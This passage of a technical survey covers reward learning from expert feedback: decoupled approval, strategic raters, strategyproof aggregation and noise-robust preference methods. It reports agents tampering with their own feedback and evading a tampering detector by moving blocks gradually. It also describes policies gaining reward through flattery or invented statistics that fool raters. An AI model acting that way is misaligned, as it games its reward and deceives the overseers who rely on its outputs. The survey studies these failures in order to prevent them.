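Suppose an agent can either do its job, which the supervisor scores 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores 0 but which adds 10 to the next score that arrives. In ordinary training, pressing the button earns 10 and doing the job earns 1, so the agent learns to press the button. With decoupled approval, if the agent starts out doing each half the time, the extra 10 points arrive half the time whichever action it asks about. Asking about the job then earns 6 on average, and asking about the button earns 5. This 1-point difference matches the difference between the supervisor's original scores, so the agent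 learns to do its job.

In general, let δ(s, k) be the true approval and c the amount that the action taken adds to it. The average update is

E[ (δ(s, k) + c) × ∇log π(k|s) ] = E[ δ(s, k) × ∇log π(k|s) ] + E[c] × E[ ∇log π(k|s) ]

where ∇log π(k|s) is the change to the policy that makes k more probable. The last term splits into a product because c depends on a, which the agent drew independently of k. Its second factor is always zero, because probabilities add up to one and a policy can't make every action more probable. The tampering therefore drops out of the average.

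Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change that feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
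| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to seek out the blocks, and it tampered only when it met them on its way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, reducing it to the level of an agent with nothing to gain from the blocks. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent it had not seen before, but it failed against the agent in training, which learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. *MONA*, a 2025 paper, also combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval, to prevent multi-step reward hacking.

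The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about, which limits what the method can do for expert feedback. If the cardiologist is only more generous than the family doctor, the extra points go to whatever the agent asks about, so it gains nothing by seeking out the cardiologist. Decoupling therefore cancels differences in generosity, which *Noise* calls level noise. It does not cancel pattern noise, which here means differences in how the doctors rank treatments. An agent that mostly consults the cardiologist, for whatever reason, will still mostly learn the cardiologist's ranking.

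The assumption fails more badly for written answers. An expert has to read an answer to judge it, so flattery or invented evidence in the answer raises its score. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing, and their guarantee does not cover them. Their simulated supervisor also judged accurately, and they trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could supervise. A human supervisor would have to judge actions without ever seeing the results.

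### Experts who misreport

So far the experts have been honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives raters a reason not to be. Recall the psychiatrists who compared a reply with no disclaimer (A), one with a short disclaimer (B) and one with a long disclaimer (C). Fifty-five rank them A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. If the three replies are equally common, B wins. The majority can change this by falsely ranking B last:

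| Reply | Honest rankings | All 55 in the majority rank B last | In addition, 11 of the minority rank C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.725 | 0.45 | 0.395 |
| C | 0.225 | 0.50 | 0.555 |

Each figure is a reply's average share of votes against the other two replies. A now wins, and it would still win if only part of the majority lied. Each psychiatrist who falsely ranks C above B lowers B's score by 0.005, so just over 35 of the 100 are enough to bring B below A.

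The minority prefer C to A, so they can respond by falsely ranking C above B. If 11 of them do this, strategic answers from both sides produce a reward model that favours C, even though all 100 psychiatrists prefer B to C.

An and Du argue that raters become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers. To carry out this plan, the majority would also need to know roughly what the others think. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that not knowing the voting rule or other people's preferences can weaken the incentive to manipulate, but warns against relying on this, just as one wouldn't rely on secrecy to protect a computer. Small expert panels may be especially vulnerable to manipulation, because colleagues in one specialty often know each other's views. The theory covers what raters could gain by manipulating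 the system, but can't establish how often they try.

### One rater against the rest

The psychiatrists needed 36 people to change the result because the reward model pooled everyone's comparisons. Methods that estimate a separate reward function for each rater and add them up can be much easier to manipulate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. Suppose the first cares only about warmth and the second only about caution. One reply scores 0.5 on both, and another scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on caution. If both raters report honestly, the totals are 1 and 0.75, so the balanced reply wins. If the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as they like warmth, the balanced reply's total falls to 0.5 and the warm reply wins. The lie raises the first rater's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75.

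In the worst case, a single strategic expert can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. Suppose one expert likes warmth, the others care modestly about accuracy, and nobody cares about bullet points. One reply is accurate, and the other is inaccurate, slightly warm and full of bullet points. The expert who likes warmth pretends to care only about bullet points, and to care about them as much as all the others together care about accuracy. The second reply can then win, although it is worth nothing to the others and very little to the expert who lied.

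Raters who only choose between answers can still exaggerate their preferences by choosing consistently, because the Bradley–Terry model treats consistency as strength of preference. A rater who always picks the answer with more bullet points appears to feel strongly about them, while one who wavers appears nearly indifferent. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the result for one method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which adds up the raters' estimated rewards. They also show that raters can gain from some lies under MaxMin-RLHF, which is meant to protect the worst-off rater.

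### The price of ruling out lies

A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy when there are k raters, even with unlimited data. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. By this theorem, any voting rule that doesn't involve chance, has at least three possible winners and never rewards lying must be a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

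To apply the theorem, they turn an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a possible reply, and each voter becomes a rater who values their first choice at 1, their second at slightly less than 1 and all the others at almost nothing. Whatever reply the training method selects is the winner of the election. If the method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule, which leaves two possibilities:

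- The rule is a dictatorship. Suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method picks a reply worth about 1 in total when another is worth about k.
- The rule only ever picks from two replies. Raters may then agree on a third reply that they all value much more.

Adding randomness doesn't help in the worst case. Gibbard later proved that the only random rules possible here are mixtures of these two kinds. For example, 100 psychiatrists might each have a different favourite reply but share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. Using the favourite of a randomly drawn psychiatrist gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give 99.

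Real panels may be far from this worst case. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study systems that choose between two given options at a time, for people whose preferences are weighted sums of known features. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes, so it does not rule out strategyproof voting on each choice separately, and they prove that such votes are strategyproof. They also show that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof in this setting if raters never make random errors and the training questions match those in use.

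The psychiatrists' panel is consistent with this result. In the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a majority that falsely ranks C above B is worse off whenever the system has to choose between the two, because the system will choose C more often. The psychiatrists lose nothing from such a lie, because the optimised policy writes A and hardly ever C. A chatbot that can write any reply is closer to the psychiatrists' case.

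Choosing one person at random and following their preferences is also strategyproof, but it can lose almost all of the achievable value when a few people feel strongly and the majority barely cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the first two, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in how strong those preferences were.

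The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) allows some incentive to lie but limits what a group can gain by misreporting, and each group still does best to name its true favourite. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) instead has groups submit reward models and make payments that depend on what they submit. In simulations with five groups, lying got the liar a better outcome, but the payment was more than the improvement was worth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that pay people for truthful opinions when nobody can check the answer. Some of these depend on agreement between raters, and a simple bonus for agreement would give an expert with an unusual but considered view a reason to hide it.

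### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method without payments, which gives up exact strategyproofness in return for better policies. It represents each expert's reward as a list of weights on known features, such as warmth, caution and length. The method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

1. Fit a separate list of weights to each expert's own comparisons.
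2. Around each list, mark out a *confidence set* of all the weights that fit that expert's comparisons nearly as well. More comparisons make the set smaller.
3. Take one list from every expert's set and find the median weight for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its value under the possible median that is worst for it.
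5. Choose the policy with the highest such score.

The median limits what exaggeration can achieve. Say five experts put weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 on disclaimers. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the expert with −1 reports −100, the average falls to −19.2 but the median remains 1. That expert could move the median only by reporting a weight above 1, which would raise it when the expert wants it lower. The trick with the bullet points fails too, because the honest experts all put zero weight on bullet points, which keeps the median at zero.

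For this to work with several features, developers must be able to adjust each feature independently. Formally, the average feature values that policies can achieve must fill a box. The best policy then raises each feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if its median weight is negative, so a majority vote decides the direction of each feature separately. The example of warmth and caution violates this assumption because more warmth required less caution. Real features are often linked in the same way. For example, a developer can't make a differential diagnosis much more complete without making it longer.

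Even in a box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in an estimated weight can change its sign and create an unintended reason to misreport. With d features and n comparisons per expert, the bound on what an expert can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound also depends on how well each expert's comparisons cover all the policies that might result, not just the best one, because a lie could lead to any of them.

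If the k experts report honestly, the loss compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

A larger panel reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of experts doubles, keeping the second term constant requires four times as many comparisons from each expert and eight times as many in total, and few specialists have time for that.

The first term also depends on the median weight approaching the average weight as the panel grows. It does so if the experts' weights are spread symmetrically, but not if they are lopsided. In the college advice example, mentioning the Pell Grant gains users 1.2 points on average, although most lose a point. The median is therefore −1, and a median rule would drop the mention however many people took part, because it ignores people who really do have much more at stake as well as those who exaggerate.

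### Strategic answers look like honest ones

In the model used by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a strategic expert's labels follow the same formula as an honest expert's, only with different weights. The data are exactly what an honest expert with those weights would produce, so a developer cannot use a statistical test on the labels to identify strategic experts and remove their labels.

The psychiatrists' false ranking of A, C, B is also a reasonable opinion. Someone could honestly prefer a reply with no disclaimer, but think a full explanation is better than a single token sentence. Asking again exposes a misclick but not this kind of false answer, because a strategic expert will repeat it as reliably as an honest expert repeats a true one.

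In the study by Jafari and colleagues, Psychiatrist C gave nearly every response a low score on boundaries because it didn't say that it came from an AI. Nothing suggests that C was trying to manipulate anything, but a rater who wanted to force disclaimers into a chatbot would have scored the responses in much the same way and could have given the same reasons in an interview. A filter that removed raters with extreme and unusually consistent scores would have removed C, and with C a standard that some clinicians sincerely hold.

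## Reward learning methods that allow for noise and disagreement

Researchers have looked for ways to learn more carefully from everyone's labels instead of removing unusual raters. Most of this work tries to recover what raters think despite their mistakes. A method can succeed at this without reducing how much a policy gains by exploiting raters.

### Correcting for a known rate of mistakes

A noise-corrected loss needs the usual comparisons and one extra number, the chance ε that the data record a pick the wrong way round. The clearest example builds on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal policy so that the policy itself implies the reward:

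r(x, y) = (1/β) × log( π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ) + (1/β) × log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels out of the difference between two answers, and the logistic loss then needs only the policy's own probabilities. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) replaces the loss for each pick with

corrected loss = ( (1 − ε) × loss(recorded pick) − ε × loss(opposite pick) ) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose a rater prefers B to A. With probability 1 − ε the data record B, and with probability ε they record A. Averaged over the two cases, the terms for A cancel, and what remains is

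( (1 − ε)² − ε² ) / (1 − 2ε) × loss(B) = loss(B)

which is the loss without any mistakes. A common alternative, label smoothing, adds the loss for the opposite pick instead of subtracting it. In the blood pressure example, slips at a rate of 20% cut the reward gap from 1.10 to 0.62. Smoothing shrinks it further, to 0.36, and the correction restores the original 1.10.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) deliberately flipped 40% of the preference labels, and plain DPO's win rate over its starting model fell by 16 to 19 points in four sets of results. The win rate of Dr.DPO, a variant designed for the worst plausible labeling errors rather than an assumed error rate, fell by 4 to 12 points.

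The weak point of the correction is that it requires the error rate ε, which can't be determined from single comparisons. For example, a 65 to 35 split is equally consistent with 65% support and no labeling errors, or with 75% support and a 20% error rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, and notes that the formula breaks down at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

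A developer who mistakes genuine disagreement for slips will overestimate the majority's lead. For example, the experts chose confident wording 62% of the time and made no slips. If the developer assumes a 10% slip rate, the estimated preference for confident wording rises to 65%, and at β = 8 the trained policy writes confident answers 97% of the time instead of 93%.

*When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate error probability for each label instead of assuming a single rate for all of them. Its algorithm alternates between estimating these probabilities from features of the responses and updating the policy. On data where the chance of error varied in this way, it predicted preferences more accurately than DPO. However, a flexible model of label errors can also mistake real disagreement for error. If 45% of experts prefer one of two replies, the data look the same as if everyone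 preferred the other and 45% of the labels were wrong.

These corrections estimate the raters' average judgement more accurately, but they don't reduce a policy's incentive to exploit raters and probably increase it. Random noise in the ratings shrinks all the differences in learned reward, including those that favour errors the raters share, and correcting for the noise enlarges them all.

### Estimating how far to trust each rater

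Instead of assuming one error rate for everybody, a developer can estimate each rater's own. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene. As *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) summarises it, the method infers the true labels and the raters' reliability together. It needs to know who gave which label, and it works in a loop:

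1. Guess the right answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. For each rater, work out how often they give each answer when a particular answer is right.
3. Recalculate the right answers, giving more weight to raters who have mostly been right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

If a physician who is right 90% of the time picks A and two who are each right 60% of the time pick B, the odds still favour A by 9 × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1.

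Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this to language models. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), infers for each pair whether the first answer is better, the second is better or the two are tied, and drops the ties. It then weights each remaining pair by how far the reliable raters agree. With H for the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote in bits (0 for a unanimous vote, 1 for an even split), the weight is

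weight = ½ × ( tanh( (1 − H) / λ ) + 1 )

where λ is a setting that controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement.

They tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 227 raters, and on HelpSteer2, using two base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and three training methods. Two automatic benchmarks compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's. RGPO raised the score in 32 of 36 comparisons with the same training method alone and lowered it slightly in the other four. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant. With DPO on MultiPref, for example, RGPO raised Llama's win rate on the harder benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came with SimPO, a relative of DPO that had failed badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO. RGPO raised Llama's win rate in that setting from 12.3% to 25.6% on the other benchmark, still below the untrained model's 31.6%.

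It is less clear why RGPO helps. It classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when every rater counted equally, so part of the gain may come from discarding contested pairs. Huang and colleagues checked this by dropping the pairs about which raters had felt least confident, which raised Llama's result from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain. The weighting by agreement seems to matter less than the inferred labels. It did not help on its own, which is unsurprising because the weight never falls below one half, so an evenly split pair always counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

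HelpSteer2 also lacks rater identities. Huang and colleagues treated each position in its list of ratings as one person, so each "reliability" they estimated may describe a mixture of people.

### When the dissenter is right

The procedure assumes that each comparison has a true winner. Huang and colleagues write that this assumption is "not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", but the calculation treats an expert who applies a different standard the same as one who is often wrong.

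Suppose the 100 psychiatrists compare many pairs of replies. In half of the pairs, the replies differ only in whether they have a disclaimer, and the same 55 psychiatrists always prefer the reply without one, while the other 45 prefer the reply with it. In the other half, one reply contains a medical error, and all 100 pick the other reply. The procedure starts by treating the majority vote as correct, so the 55 appear to be right every time and the 45 only half the time, which is no better than chance. It then stops counting the votes of the 45, even on medical errors, which they spot as well as anyone. The procedure concludes with near certainty that the reply without a disclaimer is better, although the panel split 55 to 45.

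RGPO would also treat Psychiatrist C in the study by Jafari and colleagues as a rater who seldom recognises the better response. C gave 92% of responses the same score for boundaries, so most comparisons based on those scores would be ties.

Other methods add rater reliability to the Bradley–Terry model. Liu and colleagues describe a version that multiplies the reward gap by a number for each rater, which is near zero for someone who picks at random and large for someone who follows the shared reward closely. They point out that one number per rater is restrictive, because a person can be reliable on some topics and much less reliable on others. The reward is still shared, so a rater who consistently disagrees with it again looks like a careless one.

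Measuring reliability by whether raters agree with themselves would be fairer to dissenters, but it isn't neutral either. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* removed highly inconsistent raters from preference data, the majority's verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent ratings were skewed in one direction, so removing them changed the results as well as their precision.

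Reliability weighting lowers the reward for tricks that fool only careless raters, but it can raise the reward for tricks that fool most raters. If four of five physicians believe an invented statistic and the fifth looks it up, the weighting reduces the fifth physician's influence.

### Learning a range of scores

The distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues does not need to know who the raters are. It takes ordinary comparisons and gives each answer a range of scores, described by a mean μ and a spread σ. The spread represents hidden context, such as raters' different standards, so it does not vanish as the data grow. The predicted chance that answer a beats answer b is

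P(a beats b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √( σ(a)² + σ(b)² ) )

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. A large spread pulls the prediction towards 50%, so the model can account for a split vote without giving the two answers the same mean. A second version, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call categorical, replaces the mean and spread with a probability for each of several fixed scores.

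The ranges also give a measure of how much hidden context a dataset contains:

r² = variance of μ across answers / ( variance of μ across answers + average σ² )

An r² near 1 means that the answers explain nearly all the variation in scores. On the Anthropic data described earlier, r² was 0.89 for the comparisons about helpfulness, 0.77 for those about harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined, even though the model had no information that the combined data mixed two instructions. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so an r² of 0.53 corresponds to mixed instructions in one version and to the harmlessness instruction alone in the other. A developer can therefore use r² to compare datasets, but can't rely on a fixed threshold to detect mixed instructions.

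Siththaranjan and colleagues then ranked answers by the score that each one exceeds 99% of the time, instead of by its mean score. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is μ − 2.33σ. For example, a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt might have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, because raters who judge helpfulness score it high and raters who judge harm score it low. A refusal might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer ranks higher by mean, but the refusal ranks higher by the 99% score, at −1.2 against −5.3.

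| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by the low point | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by the low point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious ranking roughly halved the ordinary model's rate but lowered accuracy on harmless questions by two points. Without it, both versions with ranges did worse than the ordinary model. The cautious rate of 13.4% was still well above the 3.7% of the model trained only on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored pairs of existing answers and did not train a policy against the cautious score, so they did not test how the improved ranking holds up under optimisation.

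The method can reproduce the votes on the psychiatrists' three replies (A without a disclaimer, B with a short one, C with a long one) almost exactly. It does this by giving A a very wide range with a slightly higher mean, and B and C narrow ranges with B just ahead of C. Ranking by the mean then puts A first, while ranking by the low point of the range puts B first and A last.

This depends on having only one reply without a disclaimer. If there were a second, and all 100 psychiatrists ranked it just below A, no set of means and spreads would fit the votes. The unanimous votes between replies of the same kind require narrow spreads, while the split votes between kinds require wide ones. The formula draws the two scores independently, as if a different psychiatrist judged each reply, so it cannot represent a group of psychiatrists who dislike every reply of one kind.

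Cautious ranking is the first method discussed here that reduces the reward for exploiting some of the raters. A trick that impresses half the panel and annoys the rest widens the range of scores and lowers its bottom end. The method doesn't protect against a trick that impresses everybody, because the range stays narrow. It also relies on recognising contested answers from their text, which the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 did only slightly better than chance.

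### Discounting uncertain rewards

Cautious ranking responds to disagreement among raters. A reward model can also be uncertain because its training data contains few answers like the one it is scoring, and overoptimisation mainly exploits such answers.

One remedy is to train several reward models and subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

cautious reward = average score − λ × uncertainty

Suppose three reward models score one answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another answer 1, 3 and 5. The second has the higher average, 3 against 2. Subtracting λ times the standard deviation, with λ set to 1, lowers the second answer's score to 1 and the first's to 1.9, so the first wins. This penalty reduces the reward gained by exploiting the quirks of a single model. But all three models learn from the same raters, so if the raters overvalue length, the models will all overvalue it too, and the penalty won't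 correct the error.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines both kinds of uncertainty. The method, UARD, scores each action an agent could take as

score = μ / ( 1 + λ( ½σ_m + ½σ_h ) )

where μ is the average of five estimates of the action's long-run value, σ_m is the spread of those estimates, and σ_h is the spread of three raters' rewards. With λ at 2, as in most of the experiments, a combined spread of 1 halves the score.

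UARD's headline result is a 93.6% reduction in reward hacking on a grid of 100 squares, where an agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 0.1 per step. Three trap squares pay 4 points although they count against the true objective. Over the last 100 episodes, an agent trained with a standard algorithm entered the traps about 4,290 times, while the UARD agent entered them 274 times. On a smaller grid with one trap, ordinary training led to 16 trap visits per episode. Discounting with σ_m alone reduced this to 4, discounting with σ_h alone reduced it to 9, and using both reduced it to about zero.

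Singha's experiments used three simulated raters, whose ratings were the true reward plus Gaussian noise. The most erratic rater's noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 on trap squares and 0.2 elsewhere. The three ratings therefore typically differ by about 0.6 on a trap and 0.2 on any other square, so the simulated disagreement in effect marks the traps. All three raters are also right on average, whereas human feedback is dangerous when raters are wrong on average. Singha acknowledges that real raters have biases, tire and change their minds, and that the method still needs to be tested with people.

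The UARD agent may also have done its task poorly. On the large grid it averaged 1.2 points per episode, while walking straight to the goal would earn about 8. On the small grid its true return settled at −4.0, the return for wandering through all 40 steps without reaching anything. The paper also reports an observed return of 9.1 for the same agent, which would fit an agent that reaches the goal, and does not explain the discrepancy. Singha also tested UARD on two simulated walking robots, where its returns stayed near those of a reference policy with a stable gait. On one robot, ordinary training reached returns about three times as high, which Singha attributes to exploiting the physics simulator.

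Dividing by uncertainty creates a further problem for language models, because the result depends on where zero is and a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. For example, if a certain answer scores 2 and an uncertain one scores 3, a discount that halves the uncertain score makes the certain answer win, 2 to 1.5. Subtracting 5 from both original scores changes no prediction about which answer raters prefer, but after the same discount the uncertain answer wins, −1 to −3. Singha's proofs that uncertainty always lowers the score assume positive values. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, instead of dividing, avoids the problem.

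Either form of the discount fails when raters make the same mistake. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object consistently fooled its human raters, so they would have disagreed little and the discount would have been small. When experts disagree for good reasons, the discount also steers the policy away from answers that one school of thought considers best.

### Keeping preferences apart

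A developer can also avoid merging the raters into one score. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make the reward depend on facts about the person as well as on the answer, so a scientist and a five-year-old who ask what a star is can have different best answers. Every fact about the person can interact with every feature of the answer, and each pair needs its own weight, so 20 facts and 4,096 features need 81,920 weights. Lee and colleagues assume that a few underlying patterns explain most of the interaction, and with three patterns the number falls to 12,348. They then choose the policy using a pessimistic estimate of its reward, which protects against overrating answers for kinds of people who are scarce in the data.

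Their policy came closer to the best achievable reward than earlier methods did, both in simulations and on a benchmark that uses different reward models to represent different people. A physician's specialty could serve as context in the same way. But the approach also gives the policy the information that Williams and colleagues' chatbot needed to target susceptible users, so the policy could learn a separate trick for each kind of person.

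Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, keep groups apart and then choose one policy for all of them. They prove that a single reward can't represent diverse preferences adequately. Their method sorts raters into groups while fitting a reward model to each group, in a loop much like Dawid and Skene's. It then looks for the policy that is best for the group it serves worst:

maximise over π: (lowest expected reward in any group) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

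They report that this worked with GPT-2 and the larger language model Tulu2-7B. According to *MPO* (2025), balancing competing goals makes such training unstable, and the extra reward models make it expensive.

In the psychiatrist example, each camp gives 2 points to its favourite reply, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. The majority gives A 2 points, B 1 and C 0, while the minority gives B 2, C 1 and A 0. The worst-off camp gets 1 point from B and nothing from A or C, so B wins. A policy that can vary its replies does slightly better by writing B two thirds of the time and A one third, which gives each camp 1.33 points on average. The sizes of the camps make no difference, so the result would be the same with 99 psychiatrists against one.

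The result, however, depends heavily on the choice of scores. The zero point is again arbitrary. If ten points are added to every score in the minority's reward model, the majority always counts as the worse-off group, so A wins. Somebody has to decide how to compare one group's points with another's, because the comparison data don't determine this.

Maximin removes the reward for a trick that pleases one group at the expense of another that is already worse off. It also gives the worst-off group great influence over the policy. If the fitting step puts a few gullible raters in a group of their own and that group has the lowest reward, the policy gains most by flattering them.

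### Training against pairwise votes

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) does without scores. It fits a model that reads two answers side by side and predicts the share of raters who prefer each, and it looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

π* = the policy with the highest value of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If one reply beats every other in a head-to-head vote, the policy always writes it. If the majority preferences of three equal groups form a cycle over three replies, the policy writes each a third of the time, whereas a reward model would have to pick a winner arbitrarily.

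In practice, the policy learns by playing against versions of itself. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* used a blend of the current and initial policies as the opponent and tested this algorithm on summarising Reddit posts. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that simple self-play may be unstable, added a stabilising step and used the resulting algorithm to train language models.

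Halpern and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer this approach to a single reward model. Nash learning has the best guarantee in their worst-case comparison with the Borda winner, described earlier. Adding exact copies of a reply doesn't change the outcome, but adding almost identical ones still can.

The guarantee covers only the preferences raters express in their comparisons, so it doesn't help when those comparisons are wrong. If a misleading answer beats an honest one in 58% of comparisons, the equilibrium policy gives the misleading answer every time. The method does limit how much a policy can gain from a single badly wrong prediction, because a predicted share of votes can't exceed 100%, whereas a reward model can give an unfamiliar answer an absurdly high score.

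### One panel, two winners

All of these methods can learn from the same 100 psychiatrists. Recall that 55 rank the replies A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. If the three replies are equally common in the comparisons, the methods choose as follows:

| Method | Reply it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit, with or without a correction for slips | B | B has the highest average share of votes |
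| Majority labels | A | A wins both of its votes, 55 to 45 |
| Reliability weighting | A, after starting at B | The minority's votes lose weight as apparent mistakes |
| Range of scores, ranked by the mean | A | A has a slightly higher mean |
| Range of scores, ranked by the low point | B | A has by far the widest range |
| Maximin with scores of 2, 1 and 0 | B | The worst-off camp gets 1 point instead of 0 |
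| Nash learning | A | No other reply beats A |

Uniform slips don't change the ranking, so correcting for them doesn't either. Reliability weighting is the only method whose result changes as it runs. Once each minority vote counts half as much as a majority vote, A's average share of votes rises from 0.55 to 0.71 and B's falls from 0.725 to 0.65. A overtakes B when a minority vote counts less than about 61% as much as a majority vote.

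No method here is neutral between the experts. Choosing B lets the 45 people who think a disclaimer is essential override the 55 who find it off-putting, and choosing A does the reverse. More labels from the same panel would not settle the choice. Liu and colleagues argue that, in general, the main difficulty is deciding whether to estimate an average, a subgroup's view, a personal preference or a robust compromise. For a disclaimer, the developer might reasonably ask which mistake is worse for the patient, but votes between replies don't record that.

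Every method in the table chooses a reply that all the raters rank first, even if the reply contains a false claim. Suppose the policy discovers reply D, which adds an invented recovery statistic to B, and all 100 psychiatrists rank it first because they find it so reassuring. D has the highest average share of votes and wins every head-to-head comparison. The raters who prefer it look perfectly reliable, its scores fall in a narrow range, and both camps like it best.

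Discounting for uncertainty would not stop D either once the reward models had been trained on enough replies like it. The pessimistic median would also fail, because it resists experts who exaggerate but not those who are sincerely mistaken. A penalty like the one Shapira and colleagues propose for agreement with false beliefs could remove D's reward advantage, but only after somebody had checked the statistic and found it was invented.

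## Collecting expert feedback and checking whether it is being gamed

A psychiatrist with twenty minutes and the original studies will probably catch an invented recovery statistic that they would probably miss with one minute and no access to the literature. Whether a policy is rewarded for such fabrications therefore depends partly on choices the developer makes outside the reward model, such as how much time reviewers get and whether they can check the studies.

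### Whom to ask

An expert's reliability varies with the subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, named this problem and built it into the usual formula for picks:

P(expert j picks B over A) = σ( c_j(A, B) × ( r(B) − r(A) ) )

Here c_j(A, B) is expert j's reliability, which can now differ from pair to pair. Suppose B is 1.1 points better than A. If the pair is about drugs, a cardiologist with a reliability of 3 on that topic picks B 96% of the time. If the pair is about diet, where the same cardiologist has a reliability of 0.5, they pick B only 63% of the time.

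Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers, each reliable in a different region of a task. When a standard algorithm chose teachers at random, a simulated walking robot reached an average reward of 259. Asking the most reliable teacher about each pair of behaviors raised this to 890. On a second task, balancing a pole, the average rose from 396 to 756, but the five runs varied so much that this gain could be due to chance. The method also requires each teacher's reliability to be known in advance, and nobody knows this for real people.

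Some pairs have no suitable expert. In the simulation, these were pairs of clips from different regions. The two answers to the 58-year-old with raised blood pressure are a similar case, since one concerns exercise and the other drugs. A developer could have specialists check the facts in each answer and leave the choice between them to a family doctor.

Specialists can also rule out an answer without knowing the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) sends each multiple-choice question to a specialist who is responsible for only one option. If there are four options and specialists rule out one of the three wrong ones at random, a model's wrong answers will match the excluded option a third of the time. A model that chooses the excluded option on 10% of questions is therefore wrong on about 30%.

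Later researchers also let the system decide when to ask. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), an agent chooses at each step between acting on what it knows and consulting a teacher, which incurs a penalty. In a simulated task of recommending conferences to a student, this agent earned more reward than one that first questioned teachers for a fixed period.

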